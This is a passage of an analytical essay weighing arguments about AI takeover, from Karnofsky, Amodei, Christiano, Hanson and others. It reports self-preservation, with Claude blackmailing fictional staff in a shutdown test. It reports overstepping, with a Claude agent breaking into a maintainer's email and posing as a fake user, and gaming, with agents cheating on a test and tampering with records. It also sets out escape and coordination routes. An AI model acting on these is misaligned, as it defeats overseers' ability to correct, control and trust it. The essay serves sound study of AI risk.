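The argument depends heavily on that assumption. British India had nearly 300 million people in 1900, about as many as there are AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario. A civil service of roughly a thousand officials, backed by an army, governed most of them. The population had no common plan and few weapons. When enough people withdrew their cooperation together, British rule became very hard to sustain, and it ended in 1947. Numbers can matter enormously, but mostly once people are organised, and Karnofsky's AIs are organised from the start.

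In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when a new country appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they take ten cognitive actions for every one we can take. Amodei thinks this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

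The 50 million people in Amodei's picture, working at ten times human speed, would do the work of 500 million. That is about eleven times the 45 million digital workers that the five largest American developers could perhaps run at the end of 2025, and the fastest services already reach ten times human speed on some work. Amodei's numbers are therefore not far from what already exists. The larger gap in 2026 was in quality, because digital workers could prove famous theorems but still did ordinary office work less well than a good employee.

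Amodei does not think that such a country would be hostile by default. He says the usual argument that training must produce power-seeking is vague and relies on many hidden assumptions, and he thinks the odds of avoiding disaster are good if people act carefully. But he thinks AI is unpredictable enough that the danger is real.

### Bodies and off switches

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people, operate machines remotely and earn money. Amodei adds that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or help to design better ones. He also doubts that a physical presence is necessary, since people already do much on behalf of others they have never met.

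Amodei's last point is the best of these. The head of a large company changes the physical world mainly by sending messages. But employees can refuse, and they comply because they expect to be paid and courts enforce contracts. An AI giving orders this way depends on the same arrangements, at least until it has machines that can replace the people.

An AI would also need electricity. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if an AI killed everyone without a plan for what came next, the power plants would stop and the AI would shut down too. A patient AI could avoid this problem by behaving as today's models do while people deployed it more and more widely and gave it most of their work.

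An AI that waits years for robots and factories gains almost nothing from its speed, because the wait depends on how fast people can build them. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since developers replace their leading models every few months and the next model may not share its aims. A model with secret plans would therefore have to act fairly soon, avoid being replaced, or influence how its successor turned out. Influencing a successor becomes easier as AI does more of the work of AI research.

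Another objection is that people could switch the AIs off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but doesn't find it very comforting. He expects that a large population of AIs could find servers safe from shutdown, perhaps because human allies officially owned them, or because the AIs had hidden what they were doing on a company's own machines. They might then gather enough strength that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and says his point is that we shouldn't count on any one way of stopping the AIs.

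Amodei's essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch, and models from the other leading developers often did the same. The experiment shows that a model may resist shutdown, but defeating a real company would take far more than blackmailing a fictional employee in a test.

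Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, is more worried about politics. Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's view in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*: an AI could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut AI down, people in the street might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it.

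These replies are strongest against overseers who wait for clear proof before acting, and weaker against those who routinely pause systems and require approval for important actions. Under routine checks, an AI could prepare its escape only if nobody refused a permission it needed. The headquarters Karnofsky describes and the confusion Christiano describes would both take time to develop, mostly at human speed.

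### What identical copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights. This is the best reason to expect that a population of AIs would act together when 300 million people did not. If one copy would join a plan in some situation, another copy in the same situation probably would too, so the copies might need very little negotiation.

Suppose 10,000 people know about a plot, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. If the plotters were 10,000 copies of one AI that always made the same choice, the plot would have a 99.9% chance of staying secret.

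Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Each one reads different text, and language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next. A model that sent a billion messages a day and gave itself away in one per million would do so 1,000 times a day. Running many copies therefore makes it harder for a model to keep a secret, provided somebody is checking the messages.

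Identical weights do not guarantee identical aims, either. If each copy of a model pursues a high score on its own task, the copies have the same kind of goal but seek different outcomes, and one might earn its score by reporting another. In a 2010 paper about emulated brains, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Developers who run copies in teams and reward the team as a whole may push language models in that direction without meaning to.

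Copies also share their mistakes. If one misjudges how its overseers will react, the rest probably will too, so asking a thousand more copies to check the plan won't help much. In "That Alien Message", the captives are a planet of different people who can argue with each other. A million copies of a single researcher would have much less varied ideas, even if they did as much work.

The copies of a model are all the same, and the overseers can exploit this because they have the weights too. They can put the model into thousands of invented situations where it seems to have a chance to seize power and watch what it does, which no government could do with an ambitious general. Any flaw researchers find in one copy, or detection method they develop using it, also applies to all the others.

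Models often notice when they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Good behaviour in an invented situation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the many cases of bad behaviour that developers have found are still informative.

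### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think arguments like these go wrong at the start. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to think clearly. They prefer to discuss *capability* (what a system can do) and *power* (how far it can change the world around it).

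Vinge's prisoner has enormous capability and almost no power, while the captors have the reverse. Vinge expected the prisoner to use that capability to gain power quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most control, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

The distinction between capability and power is useful because it draws attention to decisions that people make. A model gets power when somebody gives it a bank account, permission to change important software, or a laboratory to run. Making it more capable doesn't automatically give it any of those. The distinction also suggests that overseers can improve safety by limiting what a system has access to, even if they can't be sure of its goals.

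Events up to 2026 fit this view fairly well. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, notes that AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier. It concludes that machines are already smarter than people in many ways, yet most people live much as they did before.

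However, the world would look just as ordinary in the early years of Karnofsky's scenario, because he expects the AIs to behave well while their numbers grow. The better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people voluntarily hand over power whenever they let models run things that nobody checks, whatever the formal chain of command.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explained why they find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between an increase in AI's capability and its effects, good and bad, and that he expects those effects to take decades.

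Narayanan also allows an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This makes the exception look less remote, though the speedup is not itself a discontinuity.

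Another limit, noted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their picture of people controlling AI to "superintelligent" systems, because they consider that concept incoherent as usually described. If such systems are possible, their essay gives less reassurance about them than about the AI of the next few years.

### Other AIs on the human side

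Overseers will have AI systems of their own. If one company's model misbehaves, other models could help find and stop it. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but says it fails if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against humans.

Amodei agrees that a balance of power is unreliable, but for a more practical reason. People vary enormously, while AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way. Most systems might even derive from just a few models. Suppose there are five leading models, each with a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If these failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. If they always happen together, it is 1 in 10. Nobody knows where the actual chance falls between those figures, but it matters far more than any model's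 exact speed.

Misaligned models would not automatically be allies, either. Rebels who want different things often end up fighting each other, and an AI that helped another to power would have to trust it afterwards. Karnofsky gives few details of how AIs would cooperate, though he notes that they could, for instance, open email accounts and write to each other. Overseers who read the email would have a good chance of discovering the cooperation. But Amodei notes that even a small misaligned minority could do great damage if technology favours attackers over defenders.

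### Early warnings

In a comment on the animation of *That Alien Message*, titotal argued that a real AI would come after many weaker ones, which made "warning shots" more likely. By late 2026 this prediction had largely come true.

In one case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives Christiano's account of what seems to be the same incident, in which the agents cheated on a computer-security test to get a good grade and tampered with records while doing so. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

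*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes another case, a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude, in which people did become obstacles. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When human maintainers stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done, broke into a maintainer's email, and created a second identity that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent was apparently trying to finish its assignment and had no larger plan, but Karnofsky and Christiano expect an AI with such a plan to recruit support and create confusion in much the same way.

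Weaker systems did reveal problems, as titotal predicted, but it is less clear that the warnings will lead to enough action. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war. There are usually warning signs, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to win together. He also predicted that scattered incidents would not stop the world from using AI, and they haven't. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling newer, stronger models by November.

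Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, even if the systems become no safer. Christiano and Wiblin say that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If developers keep correcting every fault they can see, the remaining faults will tend to be hidden. A year without warnings could then mean either that training had worked or that the tests had stopped catching anything.

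### Hanson's fast minds and slow owners

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which *ems*, emulated human brains running on computers, do nearly all the work and humans survive comfortably, at least for a while. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. They typically run at about a thousand times human speed, and their economy doubles roughly every month.

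Humans can't compete for jobs in this world, so they live on what they own, such as shares and land, and anyone who owns nothing is in serious trouble. Humans begin with most of the capital. Even as their share of it shrinks, their wealth can grow very fast, because an economy that doubles every month becomes about 17 million times larger in two years.

Bostrom makes a related comparison with horses in *Superintelligence*. The United States had about 26 million horses around 1915 but only 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies whose machines replace their labor.

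Hanson expects ems to respect human property mainly because they need property law themselves. Ems make contracts, invest and save, and many retire to slower speeds that cost less. If they seized the assets of one slow and defenceless group, other slow groups would have reason to fear they were next, and everyone would trust the law less. Workers today could rob pensioners too, but they rarely try, partly because the same laws protect their own savings. As the human share of wealth falls, the gain from stealing it also shrinks relative to the damage to the legal system.

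This argument is better than it first sounds, because it requires only that enough ems would lose from a general breakdown of property. Ems wouldn't have to love humans or share their tastes.

Critics doubt that the fast minds would need to break the law, since they could change it. Taxes, fees and new rules could move wealth away from humans while leaving contracts between ems intact. Shulman's superorganisms make this easier, because large groups of copies could agree on rules that protect only themselves. There are historical precedents on both sides. Many aristocrats kept their estates long after they had stopped being useful, but colonial settlers upheld strict property law among themselves while seizing land from the people already living there.

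The time scale is also a problem. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, and he doesn't claim that humans would be safe afterwards. Two years at a thousand times human speed is 2,000 years for a typical em, and very few legal systems have lasted that long. Ems would go through eleven months of politics while a human owner slept for eight hours, and 83 years while the owner took a month to challenge a new tax.

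Hanson's case is weaker for language models than for ems in one respect. Ems remember being human, and they have savings to protect. Today's AI systems own nothing, so they have no stake in keeping property secure. Legal property rights might give AIs that stake, but would also give them resources their overseers could not easily take back.

Humans could be wealthy without being in control. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, they are rich retirees in a world that others run. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. Hanson's world might meet that definition even if every human were richer than before.

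### How good is the analogy?

These disagreements explain why people who share many worries about AI judge "That Alien Message" so differently. titotal found it a fun story but "a really bad analogy for AI risk", because the captives have a universe of computing power and their captors have no experience with earlier minds.

The commenter mako yass replied that listing the differences is worthwhile but does not make the analogy bad. He thought no analogy is good enough to reason from directly. He said people should use a model of how the world works, which stories can help test and improve, rather than act as if the most similar story were happening again. He suspected that Yudkowsky wrote partly for people who do reason by analogy, but didn't want more careful readers to read the story that way.

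Ryan Greenblatt agreed with titotal that the story is a poor analogy for AI risk. But he thought it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AIs would threaten humanity's existence if they were misaligned and there were no other serious countermeasures. Those conditions make up most of the story's assumptions. The story is fairly convincing about what would happen if they held, but it provides very little evidence about how likely they are.

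mako yass's defence is therefore reasonable but limited, because testing a model against a story helps only if the reader notices which parts the author has assumed. As another commenter complained, this story seems to reflect what Yudkowsky actually expects, including a very fast rise and no warning shots, so readers can easily come to expect them too.

### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He did early work at OpenAI, has led AI safety for the US government's main AI agency, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but he was speaking for himself.

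He said that any figure is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped for much better odds because he didn't expect them to go that fast. In the later interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Infobae reports that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. His one-year estimate had apparently risen considerably in two months.

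Part of the reason was the speed of recent progress. A benchmark from the Center for AI Safety uses freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Christiano, AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. AI's progress in mathematics in October had also alarmed him.

His explanation of why an AI might *try* to take over has little to do with how fast it thinks. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn to want the score more than the useful work it is meant to measure. As the model becomes more capable, it finds more ways to get high scores dishonestly, and eventually the most reliable way may be to take control of the people and computers that grade it. A model running at human speed could learn this just as well as a fast one.

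Christiano also cites speed and numbers as reasons such an AI might win. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his suggestion that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Those systems would have all three of Bostrom's advantages (speed, numbers and better thinking). Christiano's warning therefore supports worrying about AI takeover much more strongly than it supports the older claim that speed and resources alone would be enough.

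Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but suspects many people will doubt that an incident in which AIs seize their own grading system could grow into something humanity can't recover from. He thinks it could, because an AI that had taken over its grader might want to protect what it had gained. But he also says the AI might lose interest in further control once it had its reward, or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice the problem in time to reverse it.

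Christiano recommends slowing down now, by not training larger and smarter models until companies and governments have built reliable ways to slow down later. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that "our brakes are not good enough" for that. He thinks it would be especially dangerous for the United States to recognise the danger only after a rival country has obtained the technology. Its leaders would then have to choose between continuing work they believed to be unsafe and stopping while the rival continued.
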